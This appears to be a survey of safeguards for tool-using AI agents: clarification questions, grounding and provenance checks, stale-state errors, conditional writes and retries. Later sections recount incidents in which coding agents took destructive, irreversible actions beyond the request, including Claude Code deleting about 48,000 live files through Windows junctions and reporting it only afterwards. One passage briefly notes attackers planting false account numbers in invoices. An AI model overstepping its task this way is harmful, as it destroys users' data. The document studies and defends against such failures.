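*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure. The model lists possible questions and the possible answers to each. For each answer, it re-estimates the probabilities and calculates the value of the best action. It then asks the question with the highest expected gain, unless the burden of asking outweighs that gain.

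The procedure was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. In one game, correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. The procedure scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold, which treated both kinds of guess alike. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need a new threshold for each task, but it still relies on the model's own probability estimates.

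Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend short, specific questions that use details from the candidates' records. An employee can answer "Should I send this to Alex Chen (launch team) or Alex Kumar (customer success)?" in one word, whereas "Which Alex?" makes them work out who the possible people are. The details have to differ between the candidates and mean something to the user, so a team name is better than an ID such as `u_2071`. For two files called "launch plan", the agent could say when each was last edited. The question should also allow the answer "neither", in case the employee means a contractor who is not in the directory. Suresh Babu and Indukuri did not test whether real users find such questions clear.

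People do not always ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and a language model in a block-building task. When an instruction contained an ambiguous phrase such as "the previous one", people rarely asked what it meant. The model sometimes asked, and offered the two possible readings.

### Training models to ask

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, measured how well training can teach a model when to ask. They built a game from shopping conversations in which a customer refers to one of several items with a phrase such as "that jacket". The model earns 1 point for choosing the right item and loses 1 for choosing a wrong one. It can ask up to three questions about details such as brand or position, and loses 0.1 points for each.

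A wrong choice scores 2 points lower than a right one, so a question that would settle which item is meant is worth asking whenever the chance of choosing wrongly is above 5%. When two items are equally likely, that chance is 50%.

Without training or an explanation of the game, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the basket. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking.

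Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained it on the decisions of a program that was given the right item. The trained model asked in every ambiguous case and in no others, and averaged 0.938 points. They also trained a separate component to choose between a question and an answer that the model had written. This version scored 0.940 and did better on cases that needed three or more questions, though it both asked the right number and picked the right item in only 56% of them.

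The game makes it easy to recognise ambiguity. The model receives a list of possible items, which has only one entry when the case is unambiguous. The scripted customer also answers every question exactly. An office assistant has to find the candidates itself and may get a vague reply.

Other projects train models on less tidy requests. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a model that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes training a model to ask only when the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next tool call. Such training could discourage the polite but useless questions that Khebour and Krishnaswamy observed.

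### When the confidence score is wrong

All these rules depend on the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right. In the earlier example, it should send an email without asking if that estimate is at least 99.2%. Suppose it estimates 99.5% for each email in a group, but only 90% of them have the right recipient. It will send them all, with an expected loss of 6 minutes per email, when asking would have taken half a minute. Raising the threshold will help only if the wrong bindings tend to have lower estimates than the right ones.

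*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites research showing that language models often overstate how likely they are to be right, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can make this worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, also made agents overconfident.

A designer also has to decide whether the score should be the probability a model gives to each piece of text it writes or the confidence it states in words. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), one can be well calibrated when the other is not, so a threshold chosen for one may not work for the other.

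A single score can also fail to show whether an agent is unsure because the task is hard or because the request is unclear. Asking the user mainly helps in the second case. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the model output two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how much the request leaves out. The agent asks the user if the second number is high enough.

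Matsnev tested this method with five models on tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. In a simulated household, the method raised the average F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% compared with using a single confidence number. It needs no training or access to the model's internal probabilities, but Matsnev lists overconfidence as one of its main limitations.

A company can check its agent's scores against bindings that people have verified, but this becomes impractical when mistakes are very expensive. In the example, the agent may delete a folder without asking only if the chance of error is below 1 in 6,000. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 18,000 verified bindings with similar scores and no errors among them.

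It would be simpler to require the agent to ask before every deletion, whatever the score, or to make deletions reversible, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident. If restoring a folder takes half an hour, the agent can act at an error rate of up to 1 in 60, as long as somebody notices a mistake before the deletion becomes permanent.

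## Tracing each value back to its source

A grounding check uses a program to search the user's messages and earlier tool results for each value in a tool call. If the program can't find a value, the agent may have made it up or copied it wrongly. The check doesn't depend on how confident the agent is.

Suppose an employee tells an agent to "Email the launch document to Dana Ruiz at Northwind", another company. The agent searches the employee's calendar and finds a meeting with `D.Ruiz@northwind.example`. It then writes `dana.ruiz@northwind.example`, which follows a common pattern but appears nowhere in what the agent has read. An existence check is little help with an outside address, but a grounding check can still flag this one because it only has to search the conversation for the address.

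If an agent refunding order 48213 writes 48231, which is another customer's order, the number passes an existence check but fails a grounding check because it is not in the conversation.

### From string matching to handles

The simplest version searches the conversation for an exact match. It catches both mistakes, but it would also reject `d.ruiz@northwind.example`, which is correct but capitalized differently in the calendar entry. The program also has to match whole values, or it will find order 4821 inside 48213. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies values using rules that do this, so 10 does not match 2010 or 10.5.

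A second version normalises both sides before comparing them. It might ignore capitalisation and extra spaces, and treat "14 March 2026" and `2026-03-14` as the same date. This removes some false alarms, but how much to normalise depends on the argument. Ignoring capitalisation is usually safe for email addresses, but on many computers `Report.txt` and `report.txt` are different files.

Both versions accept a match anywhere, so the wrong order passes if a warehouse record contains 48231 as a part number. Recorded provenance is stricter because it ties each value to a particular source. A language model's text carries no record of where each piece came from, so the designer has to add one. In *ToolLIFT* (2026), each argument is either a value from the request or fixed context, or a reference to an earlier call's output. *TRACER* (2026) applies a similar rule to sentences in an agent's answers.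 The model has to cite a tool result and quote from it character for character.

The strictest version uses handles, which are temporary labels for entities that a tool has returned. The calendar search might return "P1: Dana Ruiz, Northwind", while the harness withholds the address from the agent. The agent writes `send_email(recipient="P1")` and the harness fills in the address. The agent cannot supply an invented address, and the harness rejects any label it never issued, such as `P7`. However, every target needs a handle first, so if the user types a new address, the harness has to extract it from the message and label it.

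| Version | Invented address | 48231 instead of 48213 | Correct address, different capitals | Another order the agent has read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Caught | Caught | False alarm | Missed |
| Normalised match | Caught | Caught | Accepted | Missed |
| Recorded provenance | Caught | Caught | Accepted if normalised | Missed |
| Handles | Impossible | Impossible | Does not arise | Missed |

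Even the simplest grounding check is much better than an existence check at catching copying errors. An agent that gets one digit of 48213 wrong can write 45 different numbers. An existence check catches only five of them, while a grounding check catches all 45 except any that appear elsewhere in the conversation.

### Copying errors and short aliases

Models are good at copying a single random code. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copied random strings of letters almost perfectly but often failed on strings with long runs of one letter, either stopping early or carrying on too long. Models seem to copy by finding where the last few characters they wrote appear in the original and then writing whatever comes next. This may fail in a long run of one letter because those characters match many places.

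Few identifiers contain such runs, but an agent often reads several identifiers that resemble each other. Those based on creation time, for example, can begin with the same characters if the records were made at about the same time. An agent might start copying one and continue with another, though this is a guess based on how copying seems to work.

Copying many values at once is harder. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested whether models could copy lists of long numbers into a program. Some reliably copied 100 numbers, but none copied 300 or 500 without a mistake, and some outputs contained none of the right numbers. The test counted a reformatted number as a failure, so it overstates the problem slightly. An agent that has to update 500 customer records should still pass along the whole search result instead of retyping 500 codes.

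Short aliases are a popular remedy. Bhayani (2026), in *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors*, reports fewer mistakes with whole numbers than with UUIDs, which are codes usually written as 36 characters. Bhayani attributes the UUID errors to the model producing strings that look like UUIDs but match no record. Anthropic's experience with readable labels, described earlier, is consistent with this, but controlled comparisons are hard to find.

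Short numbers are risky if they are the real database keys, since a mistyped number can easily match another record, as with the shop's orders. Temporary aliases reduce this risk because only a few are valid at a time. If a search returns three people and the harness labels them 1 to 3, any other number fails. But an agent that writes 2 instead of 1 still reaches the wrong person, so labels such as `chen-launch` and `kumar-success` may be safer. The harness should also avoid reusing labels, or "1" from an old search could later refer to someone else.

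Agents can confuse one value with another even when the values are short. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) gave models chains of invented functions in which a later call needed each result. All the values were three-digit numbers, yet even strong models often passed on a wrong or outdated one. A function that received a wrong number returned another wrong number instead of an error. When the researchers restated all the earlier values at every step, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%.

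### Correct values with no literal source

Some correct values do not appear in the conversation in a form that a program can match. The agent has to turn "tomorrow" into a date. A user who owes two months' rent at $850 a month needs to pay $1,700. If the user doesn't mention an optional setting, the right value may be the tool's default.

Ma and colleagues' data shows how common this is. One of their benchmarks, ComplexFuncBench, involves tasks such as booking travel. It has 1,639 correct argument values and 999 wrong ones written by real models. Suppose a program flagged every value that matched nothing in the full conversation, even after normalisation:

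- It would catch 747 of the 999 wrong values, a recall of 75%.
- It would flag 462 of the 1,639 correct values, a false-alarm rate of 28%.
- Its precision would be 62%.

On a second benchmark, about company finances, 29% of the correct values matched nothing.

The program also has to search the complete conversation, because harnesses often shorten old tool results to save space. Ma and colleagues note that one of OpenAI's developer tools trims older results longer than 500 characters. In the travel benchmark, another 279 correct values appeared only in text that shortening removed. A program that read the shortened version could flag up to 45% of the correct values.

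These figures cover every kind of argument. An agent rarely has a good reason to calculate an email address or an order number, so a designer could require a literal match for identifiers and use a more flexible check for dates and amounts.

### Asking a model to trace the value

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a more flexible check called ProvenanceGuard. It runs before any action that would change something and has three stages, each of which uses a language model:

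1. It judges whether the tool suits the task.
2. It decides which arguments should come from the conversation, such as a recipient, and which the agent may compose, such as the text of a message. It then looks for evidence for each argument of the first kind. The evidence can be indirect, as with the rent.
3. Without seeing the proposed action, it judges whether the conversation would support more than one action. If so, it blocks the call.

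She and colleagues compared this with asking a model whether the action was right. They tested both methods with 11 models on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. The table shows the averages.

| | Simple question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, mostly vague requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Good runs interrupted, same benchmark (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Faulty runs missed, *WorkBench* office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
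| Successful runs interrupted, *WorkBench* (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The largest gain came on vague requests, where the third stage matters most, but that stage detects ambiguity more than it traces values. The office tasks are a better test of tracing. On those tasks, ProvenanceGuard would catch about 50 of the 62 faulty runs and interrupt about 42 of the 326 successful ones, so just over half of the runs it flagged would be faulty. The share of faulty office runs it missed depended heavily on the model, at 0.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 51% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. ProvenanceGuard cost about one cent per run with commercial models. The fastest model took 2.9 seconds, and a small local one took 7.5.

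A judge model can also go wrong when it sees only part of a tool result. Ma and colleagues tested this by hiding the correct value in the part that the harness had cut off, while leaving a wrong value visible. In random pairs of one correct and one visible wrong value, four judges scored the correct one higher only 27% to 40% of the time. Three of the judges could read the full history, and when they did, they separated correct from wrong values almost perfectly.

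Showing a judge where a value occurs can make it worse at catching wrong values. Ma and colleagues gave four judges excerpts containing 59 wrong values that had appeared in earlier tool results. Three judges accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two. An excerpt shows that a value occurs in the conversation, but it may not show whether the value belongs in the argument being checked.

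Their solution is to have a separate model read the whole conversation and write down what the value should be, without seeing the agent's proposal. The judge then compares the two. On the travel benchmark, this raised Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a checker ranks a random correct value above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Writing each expected value took about seven seconds.

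The judges depend heavily on that expected value. In one case, where a user asked for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, the researchers changed the expected value from 17:00 to 15:00, and all four judges rejected the right time and accepted the wrong one. Hiding the proposal from the separate model also helps, because when the model could see it, it more often endorsed near misses, such as a long encoded string with one or two characters changed. For copied strings, an exact comparison by a program takes less compute and is more reliable.

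### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity can also contain signs that it is making something up. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) trained a small add-on, the Latent Critic, to read those signs without changing the main model. It processes each tool call as the main model writes it, then outputs "ok", "wrong tool" or the name of the ungrounded argument, such as "ungrounded: date".

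The training data came from conversations in which a simulated user revealed a request bit by bit. If the user wanted a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on a certain day but had mentioned only Sydney, any departure city or date in the agent's call counted as ungrounded. Even a correct guess counted as ungrounded, which makes sense for a safety check because the next guess may be wrong.

Researchers tested the add-on with two small models. The table compares its AUROC for detecting ungrounded arguments with that of a separate judge model trained on the same data.

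| Main model and test | Latent Critic | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, similar tasks | 0.966 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.925 | 0.884 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, similar tasks | 0.926 | 0.903 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B, unfamiliar tasks | 0.649 | 0.630 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Latent Critic caught 38.7% of Qwen's ungrounded calls on similar tasks, compared with 28.3% for the judge. The estimate is rough because the test had only about 197 grounded calls, so a 1% rate amounts to about two false alarms. If one call in 100 were ungrounded in everyday use, the same rates would give about 39 correct warnings and 99 false ones in 10,000 calls. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh connected the Latent Critic to a working agent and told the agent which argument was at fault, the critic wrongly blocked 2.9% of good calls on similar tasks and 13.2% on unfamiliar ones.

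The add-on's main advantage is speed, at less than 10 milliseconds per call. But it needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model over the internet cannot install one itself. It also sometimes misses a value that is only partly grounded. If the user says "2 PM" and the tool needs a date and time, the agent may invent the date without triggering a warning. The add-on can also be too strict, for example when it flags the subject and text that an agent composes for an email.

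### Auditing whole transcripts

Another approach is to give a language model the full record of an agent's work and ask whether anything in it is unsupported. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They took real transcripts and planted subtle errors in half of the test cases. In those cases, the agent based its plan on something nobody had told it, made up or misplaced an argument, or misread a tool's result.

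GPT-5.4 did best on the English transcripts and was right 72.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the Chinese ones, at 64.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50% in Chinese, the same as guessing. When a transcript did contain an error, the best model found the first bad step 76% of the time in English and 68% in Chinese.

Accuracy alone does not reveal the false-alarm rate, but it does limit how good that rate can be. When half of the transcripts contain errors:

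accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

At 72.4% accuracy, recall can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by only about 45 percentage points. An auditor that caught every bad transcript would also flag about 55% of the good ones, while one with no false alarms would catch only 45% of the bad ones. Neither is accurate enough to be the only check on whether an agent may act. The planted errors were meant to be hard to spot, so an auditor might do better on ordinary mistakes.

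### False values that enter the conversation

A grounding check assumes that the conversation is accurate, but an agent can put false values into it. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, ICML 2026) measured this in an AI travel agent in commercial use. The model received a list of flights from a real search and had to present it to the user. Across 50 queries, between 11% and 13% of the values were wrong. The model changed times, abbreviated names and left out rows, all without an error message. It was about as accurate when forced to write in a fixed data format as when it wrote ordinary text.

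Some of these changes, such as an abbreviated airline name, may not misdirect an action, and the study did not follow what happened next. But a wrong time could easily carry over into a later step. Suppose a search returns a flight at 09:45, the agent lists it as 09:15, and the user replies, "Book the 09:15." The wrong time is now in the user's own message, so even a check that ignores everything the agent has written will find a source for it. If a different flight leaves at 09:15, the agent may book that one.

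Hoang found that the data stayed intact when the software sent it straight to the user's screen, alongside the model's text. This was also 3.8 times faster than having the model write out the list. If each row on the screen has a handle, the user can click on a flight and the agent doesn't have to copy the time. A similar problem arises when a harness replaces old tool results with a summary written by the model, so the grounding check should search the original results. The harness can store these even if the model no longer reads them.

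### When a grounded value is wrong

Even with an accurate conversation, a value can come from the right source and end up in the wrong place. Suppose a finance assistant receives the request "Move 2,000 from the operating account to payroll." A tool returns `acc_2210` for operating and `acc_7745` for payroll, and the agent writes:

`transfer(from="acc_7745", to="acc_2210", amount=2000)`

The agent has swapped the sender and the payee. Both accounts appear in the conversation, exist, and belong to the company. Handles do not help either, because the agent can swap those too. To catch the mistake, a check has to work out which account the request gives for each argument. A separate model that wrote down the expected sender without seeing the call, as in Ma and colleagues' method, could do this if it read the request correctly.

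Language models can overlook swapped values even when they check the data directly. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers took a table of information from published documents and deliberately swapped the contents of two columns and of some rows, which put 40 cells in the wrong place. They then asked a model to check the table. The model reported all 40 cells as correct and cited the pages they came from.

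In the travel benchmark, 252 of the 999 wrong values matched something in the conversation. The email to Alex Kumar was the same kind of mistake, because the address came from the company's directory.

A source can also be out of date. If the directory still lists a manager who left last month, that person's address can be traced to a source even though the manager is gone. Adding a second record helps only if that record is right. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models could use a register of amendments to check that a cited clause was still in force. When the register wrongly listed a clause as replaced, one model objected to all nine correct answers that cited it, compared with six when it had no register. The sample covers only three clauses, but the other model tested showed the same pattern.

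Finally, an attacker can plant a value, for example by sending an invoice with a changed account number. An agent that reads the invoice can trace the number to it, but the number is still wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, therefore argues that a check should consider whether a source is trusted or authorised. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, a system that does this. PACT tags every value with its sources and a trust level, and gives a value made from several others the lowest level among them. It blocks a call if a value does not meet the requirements for its particular argument, unless a specific exemption applies.

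Such rules are hard to set because users often want an agent to act on information from outsiders. An agent told to "pay the attached invoice" needs an account number, and the invoice may be the only place it has seen one. A rule that rejects every number from an attachment would block many genuine payments. For a regular supplier, the harness can compare the number with the one the company has used before and stop the payment if they differ.

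## Keeping the target the same between check and action

A check can be correct when it runs and out of date a few seconds later. Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete an unused test server. The agent finds that `vm_12` is a test server with no users, then spends 20 seconds planning the deletion. Meanwhile, a colleague moves a customer's website onto `vm_12`. The agent then deletes both the server and the website.

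Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which studies it in AI agents, includes changes made by ordinary outside processes as well as by attackers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that use web browsers. Let *c* be the state of the system at the check, *u* its state when the action runs, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the thing that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The error occurs when:

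*c* ≠ *u* and Bind(*a*, *c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *u*)

Most changes are harmless because the action still refers to the same thing. These are some that aren't:

| What the agent checked | What happens next | What the action reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Line 40 of a file | Someone inserts a line above it | The text that used to be on line 39 |
| Process 4127, a program that has frozen | The program closes and the computer gives its number to another | The new program |
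| `reports/launch.txt` | Someone moves the file and saves another under that name | The new file |
| A button on a web page | An advertisement loads on top of it | The advertisement |

Jiang and colleagues show an advertisement doing this on the Forbes homepage.

Read strictly, the formula leaves out two cases. The first is the server example, where `vm_12` is still the same machine but no longer fits the employee's description. In the second, nothing changes, but the name refers to one thing in the check and another in the action. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an example from November 2025, in which Claude Code created a folder named `~` by mistake and later tried to delete it with `rm -rf ~`. A check that the folder existed would have passed, but the command deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell, the program that runs commands, interprets an unquoted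 `~` as that directory.

Operating systems partly solve this problem for files. Jiang and colleagues explain that a path is not a stable reference, so a careful program opens the file once, then checks and changes it through that open handle. The program then still has the right file if somebody renames it between the check and the change. An agent can similarly turn "the oldest backup" into a permanent identifier before the check and use only that identifier afterwards.

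Shared data also changes faster when many agents work on it. Anthropic (2026) reports merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, or roughly one every three seconds. Most of these changes presumably affect different files, but an agent that read a file ten minutes ago now has more reason to reread it before editing.

### Edits to a file that has changed

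Althoubi, whose shell command checker was described earlier, also measured what happens when a file changes before an agent's edit is applied. The study used 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result of each edit fixed in advance. Althoubi wrote the edits in four formats and simulated changes to the files, such as new indentation or extra lines above the target, for a total of 23,040 trials.

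| How the edit identifies its place | Correct in a changed file | Silently wrong in a changed file |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, fuzzy match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes the lines around the change | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |

With line numbers, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. The fourth format, which selects a whole function by name, replaced the wrong function in 12.7% of trials even when the file had not changed. A file can contain several functions with the same name, for example one in each class.

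Quoting the old text works as a built-in check, because the edit does not apply if that text is gone, and the agent can then read the file again. Exact matching never went silently wrong, but it refused more than four in five edits to changed files. Its safety also depends on refusing edits when the quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi had the program use the first match instead, 2.0% of edits went silently wrong with exact matching and 2.3% with matching that ignored spacing.

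Fuzzy matching accepts text that is only similar to the quoted text. It worked well for single edits, but when an edit had several parts, 39.3% of trials went silently wrong because each part quoted less text. It never rejected an edit in that test, so the agent would not have been alerted to any of the mistakes.

Althoubi's safer program, Robust-Apply, handles each edit as follows:

1. If the quoted text is too short to be distinctive, refuse.
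2. Look for an exact match, then for one that differs only in spacing. If there is exactly one, apply the edit there.
3. Otherwise, score the similar passages from 0 to 1. Apply the edit to the best one only if it scores at least 0.90 and leads the next by at least 0.20.
4. If it does not, refuse and report the ambiguity.

Step 3 has the same form as the confidence and margin rule for choosing between two Alexes. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It uses the standard program `patch` to make changes, and `patch` put part of a diff in the wrong place. But Robust-Apply applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for fuzzy matching. For each silent error it prevents, it refuses about 20 edits that fuzzy matching would have applied correctly. That is worthwhile if a refusal only means reading the file again. Althoubi recommends fuzzy matching when later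 tests will reliably catch a bad edit.

The edits and changes were artificial, so the study does not show how often files change while agents are working on them in everyday use. The 99.1% figure applies only to cases where a file had changed.

### The junction deletion

The developer whose files Claude Code deleted described the loss on Reddit in September 2026. By the developer's count, 48,218 files disappeared from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the number of files.

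The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that most of the work went well until the agent had to rebuild a testing environment. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, adds that the developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy.

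The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and the other 87% to the live project.

The script also damaged the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's version history, and the developer had no current copy on another machine. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

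The agent had chosen the right folder to delete. The mirror existed and the developer had asked for a new one, so checks on existence, matching and grounding would probably all have passed. A check in the harness might have received only a command to run a script.

The script would have caught the mistake if, before deleting anything, it had traced every path to the file's real location and stopped when a file lay outside the mirror. The first live file would have failed this check. A simpler rule, deleting only the link when a folder is a junction, would also have worked.

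Listing the files first would have been less reliable. If the script had made the list by walking through the same folders, every live file's path would have begun with the mirror's name. Only the total might have looked wrong, and only to someone who knew the mirror held about 7,000 files.

Claude Code, like Codex, has a sandbox, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Even a sandbox would have protected the files only if its settings let the script change the mirror but not the live project.

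### Conditional writes

Databases have long had to deal with several people changing the same record. A common solution is to give each record a version number that goes up with every change. For the test server, it would work like this:

1. The agent reads the record for `vm_12`, which has version number 17. The harness stores that number.
2. The colleague moves the website onto the server, and the database raises the version to 18.
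3. The agent calls the tool that deletes `vm_12`.
4. The harness tells the database to mark the server for deletion only if its version is still 17.
5. The condition is false, so the database changes nothing. The harness reports an error and the agent reads the record again.

This is called a conditional write. The database compares the version and makes the change in one step, so the record can't change in between. Many services offer an equivalent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists the `If-Match` header for web requests, `resourceVersion` in the server-management system Kubernetes, and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database.

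Zheng and colleagues tested several such rules on a PostgreSQL database with 16 operations, including restarting a job, deleting a file and revoking someone's access. In most trials, another program changed the data just before the write. Some changes made the action unsafe and others didn't matter. For example, if an agent is about to publish a data snapshot, a failed validation makes publishing unsafe, but a new entry in the snapshot's audit record doesn't.

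| When the write may go ahead | Unsafe writes, all trials | Blocked when the change was harmless | Completed safely, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version has not changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

With no check, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. Adding a separate check just before the write left the rate unchanged, because the harmful changes came after the check. The rate reflects how often the researchers staged these changes, which would rarely be so well timed in everyday use. But a separate check gives no protection against a change that happens between the check and the write.

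Checking the conditions themselves works best in the table because it ignores irrelevant changes. The harness would delete `vm_12` only if it is still a test server with no users, whatever else has changed in its record. But somebody has to think of every condition. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and all five got through. If the company's rule does not mention backups, the agent could delete a test server that has just received the only copy of a backup. For rare and irreversible actions, it may be better to also require that the record's version has not changed, and accept the extra refusals.

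The harness should keep the version number rather than rely on the model to copy it. When the model had to write the number into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the harness supplied it. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had read. If it wrote 18 instead of 17 and another program then changed the record, raising its version to 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. Models that copied the number correctly had unsafe-write rates of at most 1.1%.

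In the main test, the three models' stated confidence distinguished safe from unsafe actions about as well as chance, because nothing the models had read revealed the change.

### Transactions and locks

A condition on one record is not enough when safety also depends on other records. The company might want to delete a server only if no entry in a separate table of websites points to it. Somebody could add such an entry without changing the server's record, so the record's version would stay the same.

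A transaction groups several reads and writes so that either all the writes take effect or none do. At the strictest setting, called serializable, the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time. The harness starts a transaction, reads the server's record and the table of websites, checks the rule and makes the change. If a colleague adds a website at the same time in another serializable transaction, and the two conflict, the database cancels one of them. If it cancels the harness's transaction, the harness can start again with the new data.

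In Zheng and colleagues' test, serializable transactions allowed no unsafe writes and safely completed as many actions as the conditional write did. They had to be retried whenever another program changed the record, and took a median of 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the conditional write. This difference is trivial because a model needs seconds to write a call.

A lock prevents the conflict. The harness locks the record for `vm_12`, checks it, makes the change and releases the lock, while anyone else trying to change the record waits. The harness should take the lock only after the model has written its call. If it held the lock while the model planned, colleagues could wait 20 seconds or more to change one record, and their programs might time out. In the experiment, a blocked program timed out after a quarter of a second.

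A database's transactions and locks cover only its own data. If permission to delete the server is stored in another company's system, somebody can withdraw it while the transaction runs.

### Dry runs and delayed deletion

A dry run lists what an action would change without changing anything. This helps most when a command can affect many things. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree (a separate working copy of a project). Gaubert approved its suggestion without looking closely, and 30 seconds later all 29 active worktrees were gone, along with any uncommitted work. A dry run that listed 29 worktrees instead of one, and marked those with uncommitted work, would have made the mistake much easier to see.

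A command's text may not reveal its targets. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user discusses a command whose misplaced quotation marks made it target all of drive D. The user points out that a reviewer would have to expand the command in their head exactly as Windows does. A dry run should therefore show the final locations, after the computer has expanded every shortcut and followed every link.

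A dry run is also a check, so the targets can change between it and the real run. Suppose a dry run lists 12 branches untouched for 90 days, and the user approves the list an hour later. If the agent then runs the search again, it may find a thirteenth branch that nobody has approved. The harness should store the 12 identifiers and delete only those branches, and each only if its version has not changed since the dry run.

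Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake that every check has missed. The software hides the item at once but keeps the data for a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion. The delay has to apply to every method the agent can use to delete data. On Windows, files deleted from the command line skip the Recycle Bin, so a user who relies on it may find nothing to restore.

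The delay also has to apply to the items that would actually be deleted. In the junction incident, setting the old mirror aside for two days and then running the same script would only have postponed the loss. Moving each file to a holding folder would have made the deletion reversible, provided the script recorded where each file came from.

### Checking before a retry

An agent can also change its own target by repeating a request. Suppose it asks a service to delete the oldest backup and gets no reply. The service may have deleted the backup and then lost the connection. If so, repeating the request deletes the next-oldest backup, because that one is now the oldest. If the agent had used a fixed identifier for the backup, the second request would fail without deleting anything else. But a fixed identifier does not stop an agent from sending the same email twice or creating two records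 for one customer.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a harness that checks whether an action took effect before retrying it. When a reply is missing or unclear, the harness waits briefly and reads the data. It then reports success if the action has taken effect, retries if it has not, and waits again if the result is still unclear.

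Each request also carries an idempotency key, a code that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeat. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key partly from the content of the request and the approximate time. A retry could therefore get a new key if the model rewords the message or the retry falls in the next time period. Creating one key for each intended action and reusing it for retries would be safer.

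The August 2026 study covered 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create and activate a customer record and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The researchers added faults such as lost replies, delayed updates and half-finished changes. At the high fault level, 35% of replies were lost after the request was sent. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did something twice.

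| Task | Faults | Immediate retry | Check before retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
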